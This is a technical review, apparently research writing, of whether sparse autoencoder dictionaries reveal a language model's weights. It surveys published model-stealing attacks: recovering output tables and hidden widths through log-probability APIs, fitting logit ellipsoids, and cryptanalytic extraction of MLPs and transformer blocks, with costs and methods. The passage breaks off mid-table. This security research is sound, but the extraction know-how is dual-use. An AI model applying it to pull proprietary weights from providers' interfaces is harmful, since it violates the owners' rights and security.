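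The attack on GPT-2 Small measured a real property of the model, even though the result looks like a failure. At the model's default precision, its final vectors vary in only 757 directions. At 64-bit precision they vary in all 768, although about a dozen of those directions hardly matter. Outputs reveal the width that a model effectively uses. A single decoder direction from a dictionary would show the full width, because it would have 768 entries.

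The attack also worked on models that OpenAI was selling at the time. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the output tables of ada and babbage and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. They also inferred that both models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector before rescaling it. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the width, and OpenAI asked them not to publish it. The attack required an interface that returned log-probabilities and let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

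An owner could also disguise the width by adding columns to $U$ and random noise to the matching entries of $g$. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 entries wide. Releasing an ordinary dictionary would reveal the true width.

### Why the logits lie on an ellipsoid

Almost all current models normalize the final vector before multiplying it by $U$, so every $g$ has practically the same length. (Any learned gains can be treated as part of $U$.) The vectors therefore lie almost exactly on a sphere, which $U$ stretches into an ellipsoid.

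Suppose a model has width 2, its final vectors have length one, and its output table is

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A final vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ gives the logits $(2\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so all the logits satisfy

$$\frac{z_1^2}{4}+z_2^2=1$$

An attacker who knows only the subspace has $d^2$ numbers left to determine. Fitting the ellipsoid reduces this to $d(d-1)/2$, or from 16.8 million to 8.4 million for LLaMA 7B, because the normalization gives every final vector length one, and only rotations and reflections preserve those lengths. The normalization rules out the identity matrix as $U$, for example, because the final vectors would then be the logits themselves, whose lengths range from 1 to 2.

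Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on a very small model, Pythia-14M. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated the cost for larger models in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. An ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the 1.2 million outputs needed for babbage-002 would cost about $1,000. The outputs for gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $150,000, assuming a width of 4,650, which is an upper estimate. For a model as wide as Llama 3 70B, they would cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices.

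Computing the fit is even harder than paying for the data. The running time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a fit at width 8,192 takes about a billion times as long as one at width 256, the largest that Finlayson and colleagues timed. They extrapolate that fitting a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on 64 processors. This rough estimate applies to the algorithms they know of, and they do not rule out a faster one.

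In another test, on a language model with one million parameters and a width of 64, the method recovered an ellipsoid that closely matched the true one in centre, orientation and axis lengths. The recovered lengths were slightly too small because the model adds a small constant during normalization, which leaves the final vectors just inside the sphere.

An attacker with access to activations could find the model's output table by linear regression. For a model of width 8,192, this would take 8,192 linearly independent final vectors and their logits, and would give the table in the model's own coordinates. Fitting the ellipsoid from outputs alone requires 33.6 million outputs and still leaves the rotation unknown.

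### What a dictionary would add to the output table

The leftover rotation makes no difference to what the model computes. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(UQ^\top)(Qg)=Ug$$

For example, an output row (2, 1) and a final vector (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 2. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−1, 2) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the score is still 2. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rotation can be applied to the whole residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues describe, even in models with normalization and learned gains. With LayerNorm, the rotation must also preserve the direction in which all entries are equal.

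A dictionary of the normalized final vectors could reveal the rotation, if its directions are in the model's own coordinates. An attacker who has fitted the ellipsoid can compute a rotated copy of the final vector for any prompt. They could train a dictionary on those copies, match its latents with the released ones, and look for the rotation that maps one set of directions to the other. Rotations preserve the unit length of decoder directions, so this avoids the unknown scales that complicate matching across a general linear map. In principle, $d$ linearly independent pairs are enough, but two independently trained dictionaries never match perfectly, so the attacker would fit the best rotation to many more pairs.

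Releasing the covariance of the final vectors would make the rotation easier to recover. The attacker can compute the same covariance in rotated coordinates and line up the principal axes of the two matrices. If no two axes have equal variance, this determines the rotation except for the sign of each axis, and the average final vector would usually determine the signs.

For a model of width 4,096, the dictionary would then have supplied 8.4 million numbers' worth of information about the weights. This information would not make a copy of the model work any better, but it would help the attacker combine the output table with other releases. For example, multiplying the table by a latent's decoder direction shows which tokens that latent directly promotes.

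### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that much of the layer below cannot be recovered from outputs. It is a small study by a single independent researcher, and its toy network has a 64-entry stream and one MLP of 32 tanh neurons, followed by normalization and an output table. The MLP's inputs occupy only eight of the 64 dimensions, so each neuron's input weights can change in the other 56 without affecting the output. This leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the 2,048 input weights free. When Khilar made large changes of this type, the logits moved by about $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

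The outputs don't fully determine the other 256 weights either, because they don't show which MLP input produced each output. The number of neurons is also uncertain. Khilar added two neurons with identical input weights and opposite output vectors, and they cancelled exactly, leaving the outputs unchanged.

The share of free weights is 87.5% because the experiment used inputs in only eight of 64 dimensions. With inputs in 60 dimensions, it would be about 6%. Real models are probably closer to the second case, since Carlini and colleagues found that the final vectors of five of their six models vary in practically every direction. That evidence is indirect because the final vectors are not the inputs of the last MLP.

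### MLPs and whole blocks from chosen inputs

Several studies from 2026 recovered layers in the middle of a network, but they gave the attacker much more access. The attacker knows the architecture, can send any vectors directly into one component, and sees the output vectors.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) attacks gated MLPs from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) studies ungated MLPs in small image classifiers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) recovers attention and an MLP together, including the normalization and residual connections around them, from blocks with synthetic weights. In that paper, the attacker sees only the block's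 final output for the last token.

| Study | Target | What they recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Fu | Six Qwen MLPs at high precision, with all 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs | Gate, input and output weights | Median output error below 0.001% |
| Shi and Fu | One Gemma MLP at high precision, with all 1,152 inputs and outputs | Gate, input and output weights | Median output error below 1% |
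| Shi and Fu | Four MLP tests at ordinary precision | Gate, input and output weights | Median output error of 0.3% to 4.6% |
| Hasan and Vassilev | MLPs in vision transformers | Directions of the neurons' input weights | Average cosine similarity of 0.92 with GELU and 0.94 with SiLU |
| Zheng and colleagues | One block with up to 1.05 million parameters | Attention products and MLP weights | Output error of at most 0.8% at 16 bits and about $10^{-15}$ at 64 bits |

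Hasan and Vassilev built a copy of the MLP by keeping the recovered directions fixed and fitting the rest to the original MLP's outputs. When the copy replaced the original, the image classifier gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images.

The block in the last row is still small compared with a single MLP in Gemma 2 9B, which has about 147 times as many parameters. Zheng and colleagues also report concurrent work from November 2026 that recovers small synthetic transformers with several layers. That attack uses very high-precision arithmetic and the final stream vectors of every token.

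These attacks depend on small differences between outputs, which rounding can erase. None of Shi and Fu's four tests at ordinary precision reproduced every stored weight, although the recovered MLPs behaved much like the originals.

A rebuilt network can also match the original's predictions even when its weights are noticeably less accurate. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt small fully connected networks with help that a real attacker would not have, including gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. When they stopped using the true weights to choose the sign of each neuron's weight vector, they got more signs wrong, but the rebuilt networks still agreed closely with the originals. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic design, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons when the network used Leaky ReLU, which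 lets a small part of negative values through, but none when it used ordinary ReLU.

The results for attention are more theoretical. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that chosen inputs can determine the query–key and value–output products of a single attention head exactly. This is impossible in general with several heads. If two heads have the same attention pattern, for example, only the sum of their value–output products affects the output. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) instead gives a method for recovering a reduced, canonical set of heads.

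### Chosen inputs and ordinary text

A chosen input can isolate one part of a calculation in a way that text almost never does. Take one neuron of a gated MLP that uses SiLU, with gate weights $w_{\text{gate}}$, input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ and output vector $v$. If the attacker sends a vector $x$ and then $-x$, the two outputs add up to

$$(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,v$$

Combining the outputs for a vector and its exact negative cancels the SiLU function and leaves a simple product. Shi and Fu use this identity to find the signs of the gate weights. Text would almost never produce both vectors at the same layer.

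Shi and Fu also use inputs of very different sizes, with a typical entry of 0.04 in some tests and 30 in others, because a very small or very large input makes the nonlinear function easier to handle. In a complete model, normalization keeps the MLP's input at a nearly constant length, so inputs like these would never reach it. Someone using the public interface can also send only tokens and see only the model's final output. Shi and Fu say that working out an MLP's responses from those outputs remains unsolved.

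An attacker who has only statistics on ordinary text has neither advantage, because the text determines which activations occur. Bhattamishra and colleagues draw a similar contrast for attention, where the weights are straightforward to recover with chosen inputs but difficult to recover from random examples.

Recovering weights is difficult but possible, at least in small networks. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) recovered neurons' input weights using ordinary data, such as the target network's training examples. They trained several wider networks to imitate the target, then looked for weight vectors that recurred across these copies. A copy can match the target perfectly only if it contains each of the target's neurons, up to sign or scale, while its surplus neurons vary from copy to copy. The method also recovered the layer sizes, with fewer than 10%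 extra neurons. However, it needs each input paired with its output, and a dictionary of a single layer doesn't contain such pairs.

An evaluator inside a sealed facility may have access much closer to what the 2026 attacks require. Interpretability researchers often replace an activation with a vector they choose and record what the later layers do. If the facility lets them export the next block's output vectors, they have almost exactly the access that Zheng and colleagues assume. A model's owner should worry more about a large log of such experiments than about a dictionary trained on ordinary text.

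No published study appears to have tried to recover a model's weights from a sparse autoencoder dictionary, either alone or together with activation statistics. The closest experiment is by Korznikov and colleagues, who had the true weights and measured how closely the dictionary matched them. Their average similarity was 0.465, about half of what Hasan and Vassilev achieved with chosen inputs, although Korznikov and colleagues compared output vectors and Hasan and Vassilev compared input weights. A direct test would be easy to set up with an open model. One team could train a dictionary and give it, without the weights, to a second team that would try to reconstruct as much of the model as possible.

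## Dictionaries trained on models with different weights

If a dictionary encodes a model's weights, changing the weights should change the dictionary. Researchers have compared dictionaries across weight changes ranging from replacing every weight with a random number to fine-tuning a model on one narrow task. Most wanted to know whether dictionaries are useful for interpretability, so they often compared scores rather than the dictionaries' directions.

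### Dictionaries for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the largest change, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained dictionaries on the residual streams of five variants:

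| Variant | Token embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Values before training began | Values before training began |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random |
| Control | New random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

In the two randomized variants, each random matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced. The architecture, text and autoencoder recipe were the same across models. Each autoencoder had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, activated 32 latents in total on each token, and was trained on 100 million tokens.

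Heap and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each dictionary with an automated test. The language model Llama 3.1 70B read passages on which a latent fired and wrote a description of the latent. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

The trained and randomized models had similar scores, far above the control. The paper plots the averages as curves, but an appendix lists scores for two randomly chosen latents per layer in the 6.9B model. Over layers 0 to 16, these ten latents average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the randomized model with trained embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. Ten latents are too few to tell whether the trained and randomized models differ. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance showed a similar pattern,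 and the results persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents or, for some models, used ten times as much text.

Token entropy did separate the trained models from the random ones. It is zero if a latent fires on only one word or word piece, and rises as the latent's activity spreads over more of the vocabulary. It increased with depth in trained models and stayed lower in random ones. At layer 16 of the 6.9B model, the two latents listed for the trained model have entropies of 0.41 and 0.54, while the two listed for the randomized model with trained embeddings have entropies of 0.001 and 0.15. One of the trained latents responds to various words about funerals and memorials, while the random latent with the lowest entropy fires on "record". Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

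Heap and colleagues criticize average scores for mostly missing the difference in complexity between latents from trained and random models. They do not conclude that dictionaries of trained models capture nothing extra. Even the simple latents could matter to a model's owner, because single-token latents may reveal part of the embedding table, whether the weights are trained or random.

### How a random network preserves sparse structure

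Suppose that an activation is a sum of a few directions plus a little noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ contains their strengths, most of them close to zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The strengths $z$ are unchanged, so the output is just as sparse for any $W$. Only the directions change, from the columns of $D$ to the columns of $WD$.

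In a transformer, the simplest source of sparsity is the text, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. The residual connection carries that token's embedding into every later layer. The text can produce sparsity this way even when embeddings are random, as long as each token always has the same one. The control removes that consistency, which probably explains why its latents were so hard to describe.

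The formula covers only linear maps, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a random two-layer MLP. The data had 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. For comparison, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. Before the MLP, an autoencoder needed far less activity to explain the same share of variance in the sparse data as in the noise. After the MLP, the gap was much smaller. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve existing structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

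### Similar scores with different directions

A score can stay exactly the same while every direction in the dictionary changes. Suppose that $W$ is a rotation $Q$. Rotating every encoder vector $w$ along with the activations leaves each latent's strength unchanged:

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qx)+b = w\cdot x+b$$

If the decoder rotates too, the reconstruction error is also the same. Each latent fires on the same tokens, so sparsity, explained variance and interpretability scores are identical. But a quarter turn takes the decoder direction (1, 0) to (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original. As with the output table, matched latents would reveal $Q$, but the scores are the same for every $Q$. Heap and colleagues' main results are scores, so they don't show how much the directions depend on the weights.

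In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed, usually Gemma 2 2B, and instead changed how the autoencoder was trained. They froze its decoder directions at their random starting values but let the encoder learn. One test measured how well a single latent could identify a concept such as sentiment or a programming language. With 225 active latents, the autoencoder with the frozen decoder had an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one.

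Explained variance was more sensitive, falling from 0.85 to 0.58 with 160 active latents when the decoder directions were random. It recovered to 0.79 when the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions either uniformly or with the covariance of the activations. Uniform random directions contain no information about the model's weights, and the others contain only what the covariance reveals. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the decoder directions reveal much about a model.

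### One set of latents for several models

Models from different companies have unrelated weights, but they learn from similar text. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) were among the first to compare dictionaries trained separately on different models, in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) write in *SharedSAE* that matching latents after training typically pairs only a minority of them. They instead trained one autoencoder for four models together.

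The models were versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. Training often used all four models together to select the 128 active latents, and each model's latent activations also had to work in the other models' decoders.

When latents were later selected separately for each model, the shared autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 83% for autoencoders dedicated to one model. On average, 59 of the 128 latents selected for a given piece of text were the same in all four models. The correlation between a latent's strengths in different models was 1.8 times as high as with dictionaries trained separately and matched afterwards.

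In the result most relevant to weights, combining the latent strengths from one model with the decoder of another explained 75% of the variance in the second model's activations, compared with 80% using the second model's own strengths. The mixed version also needed the overall size of the second model's latent values. Most of what the strengths contain is therefore common to the models, as one would expect if they mainly reflect the text. The directions differ, and each model has its own table of them.

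The dictionaries agree partly because training directly rewarded agreement. The experiment shows that a shared set of latents is possible, but independently trained dictionaries could still divide up the activations quite differently. It also can't measure sensitivity to small weight changes, because the training rewards agreement even between unrelated models.

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) share the encoder and decoder as well. Small adapters first translate each model's activations into a common space, which a single dictionary of 32,768 latents describes. For any two models, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same. This was also true of pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary. Since the dictionary still works for OLMo, it can't depend much on OLMo's particular weights. The information specific to each model must be mostly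 in its adapters.

An adapter can be much smaller than a dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps, which are a matrix multiplication plus a constant, to convert a small model's dictionary into one for a larger model. Training from the converted dictionary could take half as much compute as training from scratch. For models with widths of 2,048 and 4,096, a map in each direction, one for the encoder and one for the decoder, would take about 17 million numbers, while a dictionary with 131,072 latents on the larger model has 1.1 billion. If the small model is public, the converted dictionary can reveal no more about the large model than the maps do, and they have less than 2% as many numbers. Further training would add information, but the converted dictionary already provides much of what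 training from scratch would have to learn.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which continues text, to answer requests. It usually changes the weights much less than training a new model would. Researchers have mostly tested whether a dictionary trained on the base model still works on the tuned one. They replace the tuned model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

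A dictionary trained on a base model usually also works on the chat version of that model. The 2024 post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that base dictionaries from the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B did about as well on the chat versions as dictionaries trained for them. For Mistral, the base dictionary increased the chat model's prediction loss by 0.10, and the chat model's own dictionary increased it by 0.08. Explained variance differed more, at 61% for the base dictionary and 69% for the chat model's own. These comparisons exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations, on which the transfer failed.

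Other models gave similar results:

- A Gemma Scope dictionary added 0.863 to the loss of the base version of Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 to that of the chat version, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024).
- In *Llama Scope* (2024), a base dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B added 0.162 to the loss of the base model and only 0.090 to that of the instruction-tuned one. The paper cautions that the tuned model's tasks may simply be less sensitive to errors.
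- *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Base dictionaries transferred well at five of them, but not at the deepest, layer 27.

The first version of Gemma 2B was an exception. The dictionary trained on its base model failed on the chat model, which the 2024 post attributes to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a study of fine-tuned Gemma and Mistral models, likewise found that dictionaries transferred better when the two models' activations were more alike. A failed transfer can therefore reveal a large change in the weights, but dictionaries can still transfer after smaller changes.

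A simple calculation gives an idea of how small. Take a linear map and change its weights so that the outputs gain a new component, $r$ times as large as the original outputs and uncorrelated with them. Suppose that a dictionary used to leave a share $u$ of the variance unexplained and captures none of the new component. The unexplained share becomes

$$\frac{u+r^2}{1+r^2}$$

If $u$ is 30%, a 10% change raises it to 30.7%, and a 1% change raises it to 30.007%. Ognev and colleagues found that explained variance differed by up to 0.3 percentage points between training runs with different random seeds. If that is typical, comparing the explained variance of separately trained dictionaries would not detect changes below about 6%. Directions could be more sensitive than explained variance, but they also vary much more between seeds.

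In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose another explanation for successful transfer, that the tuned model still uses the base model's features but with a different distribution. If so, how often and how strongly latents fire would reveal more about the tuning than the decoder directions would.

Gemma Scope 2 makes use of the similarity. McDougall and colleagues started with copies of the base model's dictionaries and fine-tuned them on chat responses. Starting from copies made training faster and the two versions directly comparable. But the two versions may be similar only because of this shared start, so their similarity is poor evidence that the weights are similar.

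The shared starting point could still help to detect small changes, since latent 500 in the tuned dictionary began as latent 500 in the base one and nobody has to match them up. The remaining problem is that the text changed together with the weights. A direction may have moved because chat responses contain different material from web pages. A cleaner test would continue training two copies of the base dictionary on the same responses in the same order, one with the base model's activations and the other with the tuned model's. Researchers could repeat it with models partway between the two:

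$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

Reducing $\alpha$ until the two dictionaries were no more different than two runs on the same model would measure the smallest detectable change directly.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two models at once, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version. Each latent has a single activation strength but two decoder directions, one for each model. If a latent's decoder direction for the base model has length zero, the latent appears to represent something that only the tuned model has.

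In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With an L1 penalty, 3,176 latents appeared to be unique to the chat model, but most of them also described something in the base model. The penalty can shrink a latent's base-model direction to zero when the base model uses it only weakly. In other cases, the base model has the same concept but the crosscoder reconstructs it from different latents.

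A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty largely avoided both problems. Its chat-only latents included several for refusing requests and one for false statements by the user. About 40% fired mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns.

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between the models their crosscoders captured. They took the base model's activation, replaced the part the crosscoder could reconstruct with the chat model's version, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. This closed 78% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response but only 59% over full responses, where replacing the reconstruction errors instead closed slightly more. A released crosscoder would therefore leave out a large part of what tuning had changed. It also can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that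 has started to fire in different places.

Smaller weight changes are harder to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. A method succeeded if it found a latent whose top examples matched the new behaviour and which could also produce that behaviour. Crosscoders with a fixed limit on active latents succeeded for five models when the limit was 200 and four when it was 400, while another method, DSF, succeeded for six. The paper's own method succeeded for all ten, because it reserves some latents for differences between the original and fine-tuned models and trains them on those differences. Narrow fine-tuning evidently leaves detectable traces in the activations, but an ordinary crosscoder often uses its latents for what the models have in common.

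Crosscoders can also compare models with unrelated weights. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They looked for latents whose descriptions suggested a difference in behaviour, then tested those latents by adding them to the models' activations.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the dictionary fixed instead. It fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and passes the changes in activations through the original Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. This avoids the noise of retraining the dictionary, so any change in the latents must come from the model.

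In this design, as with crosscoders, the information about the new weights comes from the tuned model's activations. Anyone with both models' activations on the same text can subtract one set from the other and detect, without a dictionary, any weight change that affects them by more than rounding error. The dictionary helps describe the change. If a company has privately fine-tuned an open model, only the difference from the public weights is secret. Releasing paired activations therefore exposes much more than pointing to the base model's public dictionary, which contains nothing about the private tuning.

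## Dictionaries retrained on the same model

When researchers train two dictionaries on the same activations with the same recipe, only the random seed can make them differ. Retraining therefore gives an idea of how much of a dictionary comes from the seed. With the text and the recipe fixed, the last term in

$$I(W;D) = H(D) - H(D\mid W)$$

is the uncertainty about the dictionary for someone who knows the weights but not the seed. If every seed gave the same dictionary, this term would be zero. If different seeds gave unrelated dictionaries, it would be nearly as large as $H(D)$, and the dictionary would hold almost no information about the weights.

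Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret, because the runs share the training text and training recipe as well as the model, and any of these could produce it. For example, an autoencoder whose decoder was fixed to the same table of random numbers in every run would have a perfectly reproducible dictionary with no information about the model.

### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the outputs of an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the two sets of latents one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent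 with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Many of the other latents still had clear descriptions. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight, so a fair number of the latents that one retraining misses turn up in another. Even a "shared" latent can change between dictionaries, because two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

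In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. On average, about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to a given latent's. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test did not compare encoders, and the model, site and dictionary size also differed.

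Individual latents varied widely around the average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable and unstable latents. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling, such as words starting with "Tro". Removing unstable latents reduced explained variance much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The share of stable latents fell sharply in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the text and the recipe can't be the only reasons for the stability.

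### The sparsity method

How reproducible a dictionary is depends heavily on how training makes it sparse. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several methods on the same GPT-2 layer with 16,384 latents:

| Method | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
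| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest latent activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents.

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 dictionaries were more consistent across training runs than TopK ones. One possible reason is that an L1 penalty, unlike a fixed limit on active latents, distinguishes between solutions that use the same number of latents at different strengths. Tighter limits also improve consistency. Raising the limit from 32 to 80 active latents increased the unstable share of a TopK dictionary from 5.3% to 11.8%.

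The stable latents of an L1 dictionary may still depend partly on the method. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each architecture can detect only concepts whose activations form certain shapes. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a concept whose activations are surrounded by those of other concepts. Dictionaries trained from different seeds would all miss that concept in the same way, so they would agree for a reason unrelated to the weights.

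### Reproducible subspaces

Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane, and an autoencoder has three latents for them. Directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can rebuild any point on the circle with at most two active latents. Directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees do equally well, and so does every other rotation of the three. Which rotation training finds depends on the random seed. Each direction in the first set has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest directions in the second, so a comparison of individual latents would find no match, even though both sets span the same plane.

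Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They took the main axes of the unstable directions in one dictionary and measured how much of the unstable directions in another dictionary lay along them. The share was almost as large for the second dictionary as for the first. The individual directions change with the seed, but they stay in roughly the same region of the space.

The researchers also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, placing 20 of the directions in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared under almost every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The latents for the plane still spanned a much more similar subspace across seeds than chance would predict. Crowding in a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though it may not be the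 cause of every unstable latent in a real model.

In GPT-2 the shared region is large. Its effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to those where the directions vary little, was between 450 and 500 out of 768. Sets of stable latents of the same size had about 620. For a rough idea of what the region reveals, treat it as an exact subspace of 475 dimensions. Specifying a subspace of $r$ dimensions within $d$ takes

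$$r(d-r) = 475\times 293 \approx 139{,}000$$

numbers. Placing about 1,600 unstable directions inside it takes another 474 numbers each, or roughly 760,000. So the subspace, which is information about the model on this text, accounts for about 15% of the description. The choice of directions within it accounts for the other 85%, and most of that choice comes from the seed.

If an owner publishes the seed, the choice of directions also gives information about the weights. Like a hash, this information is mainly useful for checking a suspected copy, because nobody has a method for recovering the weights from the chosen directions.

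Releasing several dictionaries of the same activations also helps an outsider, who can keep the directions that recur and discard the rest. Martinelli and colleagues used the same idea to recover neurons from several imitations of a network. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from many seeds, merged near-duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with the most reproducible ones. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, the new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Pooling gives a cleaner description of the activations but doesn't help separate the weights that produced them.

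### Recovering 3,200 known directions

The correct directions in real activations aren't known, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, so a perfect dictionary would have had exactly one latent for each direction.

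In the first test, where all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains several nested dictionaries at once) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. Of the 3,200 directions, BatchTopK found three with a similarity above 0.8.

In the second test, the most common directions were active about 6% of the time and the rarest about three times in a million. Each of the four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other methods recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

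A dictionary can therefore reconstruct data well with very few of the right directions, even when the data really is a sparse sum. If the right directions were neuron output vectors, a dictionary could reconstruct an MLP's output quite well and contain hardly any of them. TopK's success in the first test gives an attacker little reason to expect the same on a real model, because real directions are not equally common. TopK was also among the least reproducible methods on GPT-2.

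The number of active latents can matter as much as the method. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained TopK autoencoders on a toy network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. Autoencoders with four active latents recovered all 22 features. Those with 13 recovered only 11%, although their reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller.

### Frozen and soft-frozen decoders

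The frozen decoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on real activations keep their random starting directions. Soft-frozen decoders can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A third baseline freezes the encoder vectors instead.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. "Uniform" and "covariance" are the two ways of drawing the random directions. Probing accuracy is for a single latent, and random guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts.

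| Model and layer | Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
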